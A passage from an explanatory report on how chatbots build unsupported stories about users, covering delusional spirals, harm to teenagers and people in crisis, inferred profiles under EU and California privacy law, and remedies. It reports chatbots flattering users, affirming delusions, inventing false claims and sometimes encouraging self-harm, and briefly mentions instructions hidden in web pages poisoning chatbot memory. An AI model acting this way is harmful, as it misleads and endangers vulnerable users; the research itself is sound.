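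*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst cases in detail, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled each message, and its labels agreed moderately well with those of human raters. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of their messages. They often rephrased and extended something the user had said, then added that it was unique and had huge implications. The resulting story feels like the user's own because it begins with their words.

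*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) also found that grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones. The study analysed 185 accounts of harm, about half of them from relatives, partners and others close to the person affected. Clinicians judged that 102 of the people described had delusions, of whom 58 had grandiose beliefs and 35 felt persecuted. The researchers suggest that chatbots' tendency to flatter may explain the difference. Another possibility is that people who fear surveillance are less inclined to confide in a chatbot or fill in an online form about one.

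Some cases start with ordinary questions. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two with no psychiatric history, who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice. Later she asked if it could reach other planes of reality, as with a Ouija board. It answered that "the guardians are responding right now", and she came to believe that one of these guardians was her true partner.

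A Danish man in his twenties came closer to asking for a life story when, as he told the newspaper *Weekendavisen*, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. "It felt as though it knew me," he said of the result. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He went to hospital with mania and later recovered fully.

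Two hundred pages of diary contain far more information than most users provide, so parts of the assessment may have been accurate. But the feeling of being known is poor evidence of accuracy, because of the Barnum effect. The feeling also led him to talk to ChatGPT much more, which seems to have mattered for what followed.

### Predicting a fixed future

After validation, Claude most often distorted reality through false precision, which means giving exact answers to questions that nobody can answer. These answers were often about the user's future, and some conversations used tarot or astrology. In one of Moore and colleagues' logs, a chatbot predicted that a user would give interviews, come under some monitoring, and eventually receive job offers. When Shah and Morrin's patient asked ChatGPT if his insights could make him a billionaire, it told him that he had the beginnings of a "billion-view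 idea".

Nearly all of these forecasts are flattering. A gloomy one could do the student more harm, because believing it might make it come true. If a chatbot convinced them that they never finish anything, they might not apply for another course, and the forecast would seem correct. This is conjecture, because none of the chat studies followed people long enough to compare a forecast with what happened.

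In about 50 conversations that Sharma and colleagues summarised, users who had adopted distorted beliefs acted on what a chatbot told them. They ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended.

### Who starts the story, and who keeps it going?

In most of the published cases, the user raised the subject and the chatbot filled in the details. *You’re Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had slept very little. She was looking for a digital version of her dead brother that she thought he had left for her to find. ChatGPT at first warned that it could never replace him. When she persisted and told it to use "magical realism energy", it listed traces of him online and reassured her that she wasn't crazy. She was in a psychiatric hospital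 within hours.

| Case or dataset | Where the story came from | Was memory on? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million Claude conversations | In distorted ones, users mostly sought confirmation and built on it | Unknown; researchers examined each conversation separately |
| Ms. A, 26 | She believed her brother had left a digital self | Not reported |
| Man in his thirties | He described his great insights; ChatGPT elaborated on them | Unknown; doctors saw only one chat |
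| Allyson, 29 | She asked about other planes; ChatGPT supplied the guardians | Not reported |
| Danish man in his twenties | He asked for an assessment of his diary; the delusion developed over several weeks | Not reported |

The person who starts a story may not be the one who keeps it going. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, investigated this with logs from 19 people, largely from the same research project as those of Moore and colleagues. They used a language model to label each message as endorsing a delusion or not. They then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message gives a push towards further delusional messages, and the push fades over time. After n turns, the push from one message is

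β × e^(−λn)

where β is its initial strength and λ is how fast it fades. The units are log-odds, so a push of 1 multiplies the odds of a delusional message by about 2.7. The pushes from several messages add up. The half-life, the number of turns until half the push is gone, is ln 2 / λ.

| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Half-life in turns | Average total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
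| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message affects the chatbot very strongly, but only about 5 percent of the effect remains after two turns. A chatbot's own delusional message affects its later output less strongly, but a quarter of the effect remains after five turns. Chatbots often produced delusional messages, so these effects accumulated. For about a quarter of the chatbots' messages, their own earlier messages had raised the odds of another delusional message at least sevenfold. The equivalent figure for users was 3 percent.

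Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with itself did more to sustain the delusions than its tendency to agree with the user, which most public discussion has blamed. This makes sense, since a chatbot's earlier replies feed into each new one, and people usually want it to keep a consistent character.

A statistical model in which the chatbot's messages influenced the user fitted the logs much better than one in which they didn't. However, this shows only that delusional messages from the chatbot help to predict later ones from the user. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could be making the user more delusional while the chatbot only responds to the change. The labels were also imperfect, since human raters disagreed with the language model about a third of the user messages it had marked as delusional. An experiment could determine whether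 the chatbot's messages cause delusions, but it would be unethical to try to make people delusional.

### Repeating the story through memory

Mehta and colleagues measured repetition, mostly within conversations. Persistent memory could carry it into later ones, so that a user who had begun to doubt the story would open a new chat and find the chatbot's replies still based on it. In theory, other explanations would then come up less and less often. No study in this area compares users who had memory on with users who had it off, so the evidence is circumstantial.

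Only 86 of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed gave a date for the onset of harm, and these dates fell mainly between April and September 2025. ChatGPT gained access to past chats in April 2025, the same month that OpenAI acknowledged an update had made GPT-4o, its main model at the time, excessively sycophantic. The number of people using chatbots was also growing quickly. Because these changes overlapped, the dates can't show which of them contributed to the harm, if any did.

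Some of Moore and colleagues' participants made their own substitute for a memory feature. One asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations and kept refining it. A story can persist without a memory feature if the user is determined enough to carry it over.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) found that long conversations with an AI can amplify delusion-related language, and that giving the model a running score of such language can reduce or reverse the effect. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested whether newer chatbots would continue a delusional conversation already under way, using 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals. The newer models still showed the behaviours typical of such spirals, so the problem is not limited to the version of GPT-4o that many of the original users had talked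 to.

### Adolescents

Teenagers are only beginning to put together a life story, so they have less of one for a chatbot to contradict. *Adolescents’ Identity Formation* describes how, in McAdams's approach, young people gain a sense of continuity by telling stories about momentous events in their lives. A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old what a break-up means about them takes part in this process. This could help or harm the teenager, and studies of narrative identity with human listeners can't show which.

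Surveys that Moore and colleagues cite found that 13 percent of American teenagers used generative AI for emotional support and 52 percent regularly used AI companions.

The evidence of harm to teenagers is limited. Only 13 of the 185 people in Morrin and colleagues' reports were under 18. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) gives the most detailed clinical account, describing a 13-year-old girl who had delusions of grandeur and was barely sleeping. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, starting three months earlier. She had asked about past lives, and the replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The chatbot had also told her, falsely, that someone she liked felt the same way about her.

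She later compared the chatbot to "a replacement friend". She had experienced loneliness and bullying, had relatives with mood disorders, and probably had a viral infection while she was drinking a lot of caffeine. Her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, and the mania cleared within three weeks of treatment. With so many other risk factors, nobody can tell whether she would have become ill without the chatbot. But it does seem to have supplied the powers, which became part of the story in her illness.

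There are also lawsuits, the best known of which concerns a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. According to *Lost in Delusion*, the complaint alleges that he became dependent on a chatbot and that it encouraged his suicide. The company has since announced that it would end open-ended role-play for users under 18. The complaint presents one side's case and can't establish how much the chatbot contributed to his death.

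### People in crisis

About 1 in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or several serious problems at once. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often Sharma and colleagues found a potential for distorted beliefs, judgements or actions. This may be because people in distress ask for more guidance on personal matters, where this potential is most common anyway. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development.

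Some users relied on Claude for nearly every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and regretted it immediately. "It wasn't me," some of them said. This harm is milder than a delusion, but it directly concerns identity, because these users felt they had spoken as someone else in a relationship that mattered to them.

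Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots usually acknowledged the person's pain, which can be helpful. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10 percent. Because that is only roughly seven messages, from a small group of people already in serious difficulty, it doesn't show how often chatbots respond this way in general. The number is still alarming, because even one such reply could do serious harm.

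In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI. According to Jutla and colleagues, the suits allege that ChatGPT caused psychosis, emotional dependency and suicide. *Shamblin v. OpenAI* concerns a college graduate in Texas who took his own life in July 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT supported his decision and encouraged him.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of a life story. A reply can endanger someone in crisis without describing their past or future, and a chatbot that understood someone's history well might respond more carefully. The clearest concern is that people in acute distress are less able to question an account of themselves, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, and may act on it before reconsidering.

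### People with psychosis

"AI psychosis" isn't a recognised diagnosis. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" instead, because researchers have not established that chatbots cause the psychosis. The paper reports that most cases begin with everyday use and drift into unusual beliefs, which the chatbot affirms.

Delusions often involve the technology of their time. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* points out that patients have long believed that the radio or television was sending them messages. The commentary accepts that chatbots differ in one important way, because they answer. This means a chatbot can agree with a user's delusion, which a television can't do. In *KI-assoziierte Psychose*, Augustin (2025) retells a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a 56-year-old man told ChatGPT that he felt watched and it replied that he was right.

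Many people would develop psychosis while using a chatbot even if chatbots were harmless. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people have a first episode each year. Among a billion users, that would be 200,000 people, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their beliefs. A few hundred dramatic cases are therefore consistent with a large effect, a small one, or none.

Sometimes the evidence suggests that a chatbot did not set off a person's delusions. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission. He already had these beliefs when he started spending most of his evenings with an AI chatbot. Ms. A relapsed three months after her first episode. She had stopped taking antipsychotics, restarted a stimulant and slept badly on a trip. By then ChatGPT was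 running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions returned largely without its encouragement.

But a chatbot can worsen a delusion it didn't start. Danish researchers searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots and found 181 notes about 126 patients. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, they identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use may have been harmful, including 11 whose delusions got worse. These numbers depend on what doctors happened to ask and write down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that knowledge is limited but sufficient to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

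For this group, his caution seems justified. Several case reports include the messages themselves, which leave little doubt that chatbots have endorsed delusions in people who were already ill. Whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic is much less certain. The Danish man who uploaded his diary is one of the stronger possible examples, since he had no personal or family history of mental illness and took no drugs. But he was under severe stress, with a thesis to finish and both parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses.

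### When retelling a life helps

Therapists have long helped people to tell their life stories differently. In guided life review, for instance, a therapist takes someone through the periods of their life and helps them make sense of what happened. The correlation between redemptive stories and well-being is one reason to expect this to help. It doesn't follow that a chatbot can help by supplying the redemption itself, because the people in that research found meaning in events they had lived through. The invented reply to the student, by contrast, promised a recovery from a burnout the student had never mentioned.

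Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or an eating disorder used a generative AI chatbot built for therapy. Their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of people on a waiting list. Because participants were assigned at random, this is stronger causal evidence than any of the evidence of harm. However, comparison with a waiting list can't separate the effect of the chatbot's methods from that of having something to talk to. The trial also measured only symptoms, not whether participants' views of their own lives changed.

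In another experiment that Moore and colleagues cite, people struggled to tell a chatbot's replies from a therapist's, and rated the chatbot's as more empathetic and more culturally competent. That is encouraging for people who have nobody else to talk to, but slightly worrying because an empathetic reply can contain an invented explanation, and users tend to like such replies. Among conversations that Claude users rated, those with at least moderate potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

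A chatbot could help with a life story by asking about it. If it asked the student what was happening when they decided to leave, the student could mention money, a night job, a friend who had dropped out, or their parents. The story would then include all the causes the student thought belonged in it.

Once he was well enough to reflect on the episode, Shah and Morrin's patient called it a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". This account is less exciting than ChatGPT's story of an awakening, but it includes the drugs and the illness, and his doctors could agree with most of it.

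## What privacy harm arises when information is inferred, and what does the law require?

The student who is leaving a course can't control what the chatbot concludes from what they tell it. They chose to write that they had been putting off telling their parents for three weeks. If the chatbot then saves "User is burned out", it has recorded a claim about their health that they never made. They might not have sent the message if they had known the chatbot would infer this.

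### Sharing a message without agreeing to the conclusion

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's privacy theory, contextual integrity, explains the harm. People who disclose something rely on the norms of the setting they are in, and passing it on against those norms breaches their privacy, even if they disclosed it willingly. To judge a flow of information, Nissenbaum asks whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared.

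The student sent a message about their plans to get help with wording. Suppose the company behind the chatbot infers burnout from it, saves that inference, and later uses it to choose an advert for a sleep remedy. This changes both the terms, from help with a conversation to advertising, and the kind of information, from a plan to a health condition. The student agreed to neither change, and the kind of information changes even if the company never shares the inference.

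Zaman and Hoque apply this theory to ChatGPT's memory. They argue that most users expect a sensitive remark to stay in the chat where they made it. They used a language model to analyze 179,057 conversations. It detected personal health data in 21 percent of them and classified 3.6 percent, or about 6,500, as a high or extreme privacy risk. The 21 percent figure counts health data broadly, since one category covers people who mention their age or job when asking a medical question.

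People often draw conclusions about each other without asking permission, as when a shop assistant guesses that a customer is in a hurry. A guess that exists only in a model's activations while it writes a reply seems similar. A guess saved as a note is different because it lasts and other people may read it. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an article for the law firm ZwillGen, point out that chatbot applications typically keep such notes in searchable storage. Legally, this storage may be much like any other database of personal information.

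Asking for consent in advance wouldn't solve the problem, because the student can't foresee a conclusion that depends on patterns in what many other people have written. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) calls inferences of this kind "non-intuitive and unverifiable". A consent form that listed every possible inference would be too long for anyone to read.

### When the conclusion is false

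A correct inference can expose a secret. An incorrect one can also cause harm, even though it exposes nothing, because the people who see it usually can't tell that it's false. If the student's mother reads "recovering from burnout" on a shared computer, she will probably react the same way whether or not it is true. As with a false memory, the student may have to reveal the real reason to correct her.

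In one extreme case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record or public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, in December 2020, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. In a complaint on his behalf, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT had correctly given his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons, and that the age gap between the two boys was close to a real one.

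The true details made the story more dangerous, because an acquaintance who recognised them would have had some reason to believe the rest. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, Holmen feared people would think there is "no smoke without fire".

ChatGPT may have got these details right because they were in its training data, but it could also be a coincidence. About one Norwegian in 25 lives in Trondheim, and if enough people ask a chatbot about themselves, a few will get a false biography with several correct details. Holmen's question contained only his name, so the case is better evidence about invented biographies in general than about inferences from a user's remarks.

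### Who could use a profile?

The companies that run chatbots already use what they infer about users, most obviously to adapt answers, but also for research. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, for example, Anthropic used its models to rate how vulnerable each user seemed.

Advertising based on chats has also begun. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the adverts and posts they see, starting that December. It said it wouldn't choose adverts using conversations about topics like health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. The change didn't initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

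OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test adverts in ChatGPT with American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised to keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalized adverts, and show no adverts near subjects such as health or politics. Google stated on its Gemini privacy page in 2025 that it didn't use Gemini chats to show adverts and would tell users if this changed. Companies can revise such policies quickly, so users may want to check the current versions.

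Excluding sensitive subjects still leaves advertisers a lot to use. Debt isn't on Meta's list of examples, though many people find it harder to discuss than religion. Advertisers can also learn about people without seeing their conversations. If a lender asks a company to show its advert to people who seem short of money, anyone who clicks on it reveals to the lender that they probably belong to that group.

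A similar case arose outside chatbots in 2021, when Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr for sharing user data with advertisers. *Why the Digital Omnibus puts GDPR and ePrivacy at risk* (2025), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, explains that the data revealed users' sexual orientation simply by showing that they used the app.

People who share an account could learn about each other from its memory. If one partner asks about divorce, the other may later get holiday suggestions for someone going through a separation. The memory could also attribute one person's remarks to the other, so the wrong partner seems to be planning to leave.

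A thief who gets into an account could read a summary of its owner instead of searching years of chats. Loomba and Leong add that attackers have a reason to change what a chatbot remembers. An instruction hidden in a web page or document might get into memory and influence later answers, so false details in a profile could come from an attacker as well as from the model.

In May 2025, a US judge hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The obligation ended that autumn. A court could in principle also ask for a memory summary, for example in a child custody dispute. The summary would be worse evidence than the chats, because saved notes can mix guesses with what the user said.

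### What EU law requires

The main law in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A chatbot's note that says "User is burned out" seems to fit this definition whether or not it is true. But Wachter and Mittelstadt found that the legal status of inferences was heavily disputed. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of someone's application for a residence permit was not personal data. In 2017, it held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were. The chatbot's note is closer to the examiner's comments, since both judge a person based on what that person wrote.

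The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by analysing or predicting their health, interests or behaviour. A memory system that draws conclusions about its users fits this description well. The law allows profiling, but a company must have a legal ground, such as the user's consent or its own legitimate interest, and must tell people what it does with their data.

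The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and up to date, and a company has to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. If the chatbot concludes that the user is no longer allergic and saves this, the saved data is inaccurate and may put the user's health at risk.

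Holmen's complaint rests on the same rule. In March 2025, noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and adjust its model, to restrict the processing of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to fine the company. OpenAI warns users that its output may be inaccurate, but noyb argues that this amounts to admitting the model can't comply.

The dispute is partly about which steps are reasonable. ChatGPT had stopped giving the story by the time heise online reported on the complaint, which noyb attributes to the chatbot's new access to web search. So OpenAI had found a way to make this error less likely. But heise online also describes an earlier complaint, from 2024, about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts. A saved memory is much easier to correct, because somebody can find the note and change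 it.

#### Sensitive facts that data reveal indirectly

Stronger protection applies to special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A company may not process them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

In 2022, the Court of Justice considered whether this covers facts that someone has to deduce (case C-184/20). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published part of these declarations online. One director who had failed to submit a declaration argued that publication would invade his privacy and that of the people he had to name, who could include a partner. A partner's name can be enough to deduce someone's sexual orientation (Inside Privacy, *Special category data by inference*).

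The Court of Justice of the EU held that publishing data that indirectly reveals sensitive facts counts as processing sensitive data. It reasoned that the stronger protection for sensitive data might not work if it excluded such information.

It matters how far the ruling extends, because a partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation but sleeping badly is only weak evidence of depression. Later judgments favour a broad reading. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the Court said that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the revealed information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 (C-21/23), it treated customers' orders from an online pharmacy as health data even when the medicine was only probably for the customer.

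On this reading, "User is burned out" would probably count as health data even if the student is well. But a very broad reading would be hard to apply. Someone who asks for halal restaurants may well be Muslim, and if every such request is sensitive data, a chatbot could need explicit consent before recommending a restaurant.

#### Seeing, correcting and contesting an inference

People have a right to a copy of their personal data. The volunteers in Dash and colleagues' study used this right to get the notes that ChatGPT had saved about them. Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data. They argue that the right to a copy is weaker for inferences because a company can often invoke trade secrets to limit access.

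The right to correction works best for plain facts. The student can show that "has strict parents" is wrong if the parents are willing to help. But "likely to leave the next course too" is a prediction, and nobody can disprove it yet. The Court has generally confined data protection law to the information that goes into an assessment. Anyone who disputes the assessment itself has to rely on other laws, such as those on employment or credit.

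The GDPR also restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone. EDRi cites a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court confirmed that automated credit scoring can fall under this rule. Most chatbot answers, such as a recommendation for a cheaper hotel, don't have comparable effects. The rule would matter much more if an insurer or landlord used a chatbot's profile to reject people automatically.

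### A right to reasonable inferences

To close these gaps, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right that would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but used in important decisions. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

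The inference that the student is burned out would do badly on this test. A request for help with wording is a doubtful basis for a conclusion about someone's health. The conclusion might be relevant if the chatbot used it only to choose a gentle tone, but not if the company used it for advertising, and it would certainly fail on reliability. The inference about the student's age might pass more easily, because most students are young and a wrong guess would usually do little harm.

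The proposal predates the 2022 ruling, which addressed part of the concern about sensitive inferences. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that it would also have to be reconciled with trade secrets, freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. Chatbots make the proposal harder to apply, because a model may infer many things while writing a single reply and no company could justify each one beforehand. A company could more realistically justify the kinds of inference it allows the system to save.

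### What is changing in Europe

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have undone much of the 2022 ruling. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the draft would have given the stronger protection only to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait. Traits that a company deduced through profiling would no longer have qualified automatically.

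The European Commission left changes to the scope of sensitive data out of the GDPR amendments it published, according to IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved", Newman (2025) reports in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*.

On 21 October 2026, the governments of the member states, meeting as the Council of the EU, agreed on their own version of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council's April working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), gives more detail on some of the other rules, but the October text has replaced parts of it.

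| Subject | Commission's proposal (2025) | Council's drafts (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Data might not count as personal for a company that can't identify anyone from them | October: existing definition stays |
| Sensitive data in AI systems | May remain in training data if removing them is too difficult | April: only if the company processes them incidentally; October: allowed with safeguards |
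| Legitimate interest as a ground for AI | A new article confirms it | April: article removed; October: article restored |
| Access requests | Companies may refuse requests that they think have the wrong purpose | April: keeps a clause on requests with "abusive intention" |
| Automated decisions | More freedom where a contract requires a decision | April: existing restrictions stay, with a clarification for contracts |

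The article on AI is the most disputed. noyb argues in *AI*, a post published two days after the vote, that nearly any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, calls the legal basis shaky but notes that people would keep their right to object. People who don't know what a chatbot has inferred about them can make little use of that right.

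A legitimate interest isn't enough for sensitive data, so the new article would matter most for ordinary inferences such as "has strict parents". For a sensitive inference such as burnout, a company would still need one of the special exceptions. The April draft limited the new exception to sensitive data that a company processes without intending to. A company whose chatbot saves everyday preferences, and occasionally a health condition, might argue that its memory system processes the health data unintentionally.

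None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Rudl reports that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February. The two institutions must then negotiate a final text.

### How California differs

European lawyers have been divided over whether inferences count as personal information, but California's Consumer Privacy Act expressly treats them as such if a company uses them to build a profile of a consumer. The act lists preferences, psychological trends and intelligence among the things such a profile may reflect. Loomba and Leong conclude that the law can regulate a system's inferences about a user as strictly as the user's own statements. In 2022, the state's attorney general advised that people who request their data are entitled to see a company's inferences about them, even those it generated itself. They also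 have a right to correct inaccurate information.

But California mostly lets companies use personal information until someone objects, whereas the GDPR requires a legal ground from the start. Californians can tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information, but only if the company handles it to infer characteristics about them. The EU's protection of sensitive information doesn't depend on that purpose. A Californian student could therefore ask to see the note about burnout and have it corrected, while a European student could argue that the company needed explicit consent to save it.

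### Guessing who is a child

Age prediction is a harder case, because the company draws the inference to protect the user. In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system in ChatGPT that estimates whether someone is under 18. It uses signals such as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and the times of day when they are active. If the system classifies the user as probably a minor, or the result is inconclusive, ChatGPT applies stricter rules to material such as sexual role-play and depictions of self-harm. An adult subject to these rules can prove their age with a selfie.

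The law is moving towards asking people their age. A California law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires extra protections for users the operator knows are minors, including regular reminders to take a break. Another California law, passed in 2025 and effective from January 2027, requires operating systems to ask for the user's age during device setup and pass an age bracket to apps. Children can lie about their age or have a parent lie for them, but asking doesn't require a company to study anyone's conversations.

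In public research, Zaman and Garimella's model put adults in the right age bracket only about half the time, and two of Neplenbroek and colleagues' probes classified most users with neutral interests as children. Neither study tested a commercial system or the boundary at 18, and OpenAI can also use account data. Still, both results are reasons to want separate error rates for adults and minors before trusting such a system.

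Even a fairly accurate system would misclassify many people. Suppose that 100,000 of a chatbot's million users are minors, and that the system flags 90 percent of minors and 5 percent of adults. It would flag 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so one in three of the users it restricts would be an adult. The other 10,000 minors would get the adult version. A more cautious system might flag 95 percent of minors and 10 percent of adults, which would protect 5,000 more minors but restrict 45,000 more adults.

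Whether this is a good trade depends on how much harm each mistake does. An adult misclassified as a minor loses some features for a while, which is usually a nuisance, but a 13-year-old misclassified as an adult could have conversations like the ones that preceded the girl's mania in Aquilina's case report. Nobody knows whether stricter rules would have prevented them. Erring on the side of caution therefore seems reasonable if adults can easily correct the mistake.

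The correction also reduces the user's privacy. An adult who has been discussing a divorce or an illness under a made-up name may not want to send the same service a picture of their face. Some will accept the restrictions instead, and a chatbot that treats them as teenagers may then withhold information they need.

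## What reduces unsupported stories, and at what cost?

The chatbot may give the student who is leaving a course months of advice based on the saved note "User is burned out" before the student gets it corrected. Developers and users can act earlier by changing how the chatbot replies, what it saves, how the model represents the user, or what the user types. Researchers have tested some of these remedies on single attributes and saved notes, but not on whole life stories.

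### Asking, offering alternatives and marking guesses

A chatbot can often avoid an unsupported claim by leaving it out. The student asked how to raise the subject with their parents, and decent advice on wording doesn't depend on burnout. A question makes sense only if the answer would change the advice, and even then only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the chatbot's assumption is wrong, L is what a wrong assumption costs the user, and c is the effort of answering the question. Suppose a chatbot assumes that someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower wants prices in euros. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time and the user needs 20 seconds to put it right, the expected loss is one second, which is less than the time it takes to answer a question. If the chatbot assumes burnout, is wrong 75 percent of the time and wastes five minutes of the student's time when it is, the expected loss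 is nearly four minutes. The real loss could be much larger, because the student might start to believe it.

The formula leaves out some of the drawbacks of asking. "Did your parents push you too hard?" suggests the same story as a statement would, so the question has to be open-ended. The student's answer also gives the chatbot more information to save.

Offering several readings spares the student an extra message. The chatbot could write, "If you think they'll be angry, start with your plan for the next few months. If you're more worried about disappointing them, start with why the course was wrong for you." This makes the reply longer, and both readings may be wrong. But the reading a model chooses isn't very reliable either, since Cheng and colleagues' annotators reliably preferred it for only two models.

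A chatbot can also mark a guess as a guess, as in "You might be burned out." This gives the student something to disagree with and barely lengthens the reply. However, readers may skim past "might", and a memory system may drop it when saving the note. Marking guesses also doesn't address assumptions the chatbot never states, such as the one behind an unexplained suggestion to break the news by letter.

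All three habits may make a chatbot less popular. Claude's users tended to rate potentially distorting conversations highly, so a company that trains on ratings has some incentive to keep the confident stories.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model to avoid "unfounded assumptions" about a user's age based on indirect or inconclusive evidence. It also tells the model not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

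Anthropic also wants Claude to infer a good deal, including the goal behind a request and how the user is doing. If someone mentions that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it. Stress is a safe inference here, but a theory about the user's lifelong need to please authority would be an invention. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, so it relies on Claude to tell the two apart.

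OpenAI updated the Model Spec, its published rules for its models, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully," explains how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason for the update as models' increasing need to understand human intentions in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address, which points towards more inference.

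An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and to "ask clarifying questions as appropriate". Its example was a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files, so the rule was more about misreading a task than misdescribing a person. It also let models set aside some default rules because of "user history", so a wrong picture of the user could change which rules the model applied.

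Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to an old one. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Deciding how much to conclude from the student's three sentences is a difficult case.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may fall short of these rules. OpenAI says its current models may also fall short of the new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. OpenAI has released prompts for testing how well models follow its principles (OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*), but they date from February 2025, 20 months before the new subsection.

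In the closest independent study, Feng and colleagues found that the four models they tested usually failed to recognise irrelevant preferences, even when explicitly told to look for them.

### Memory that keeps track of its sources

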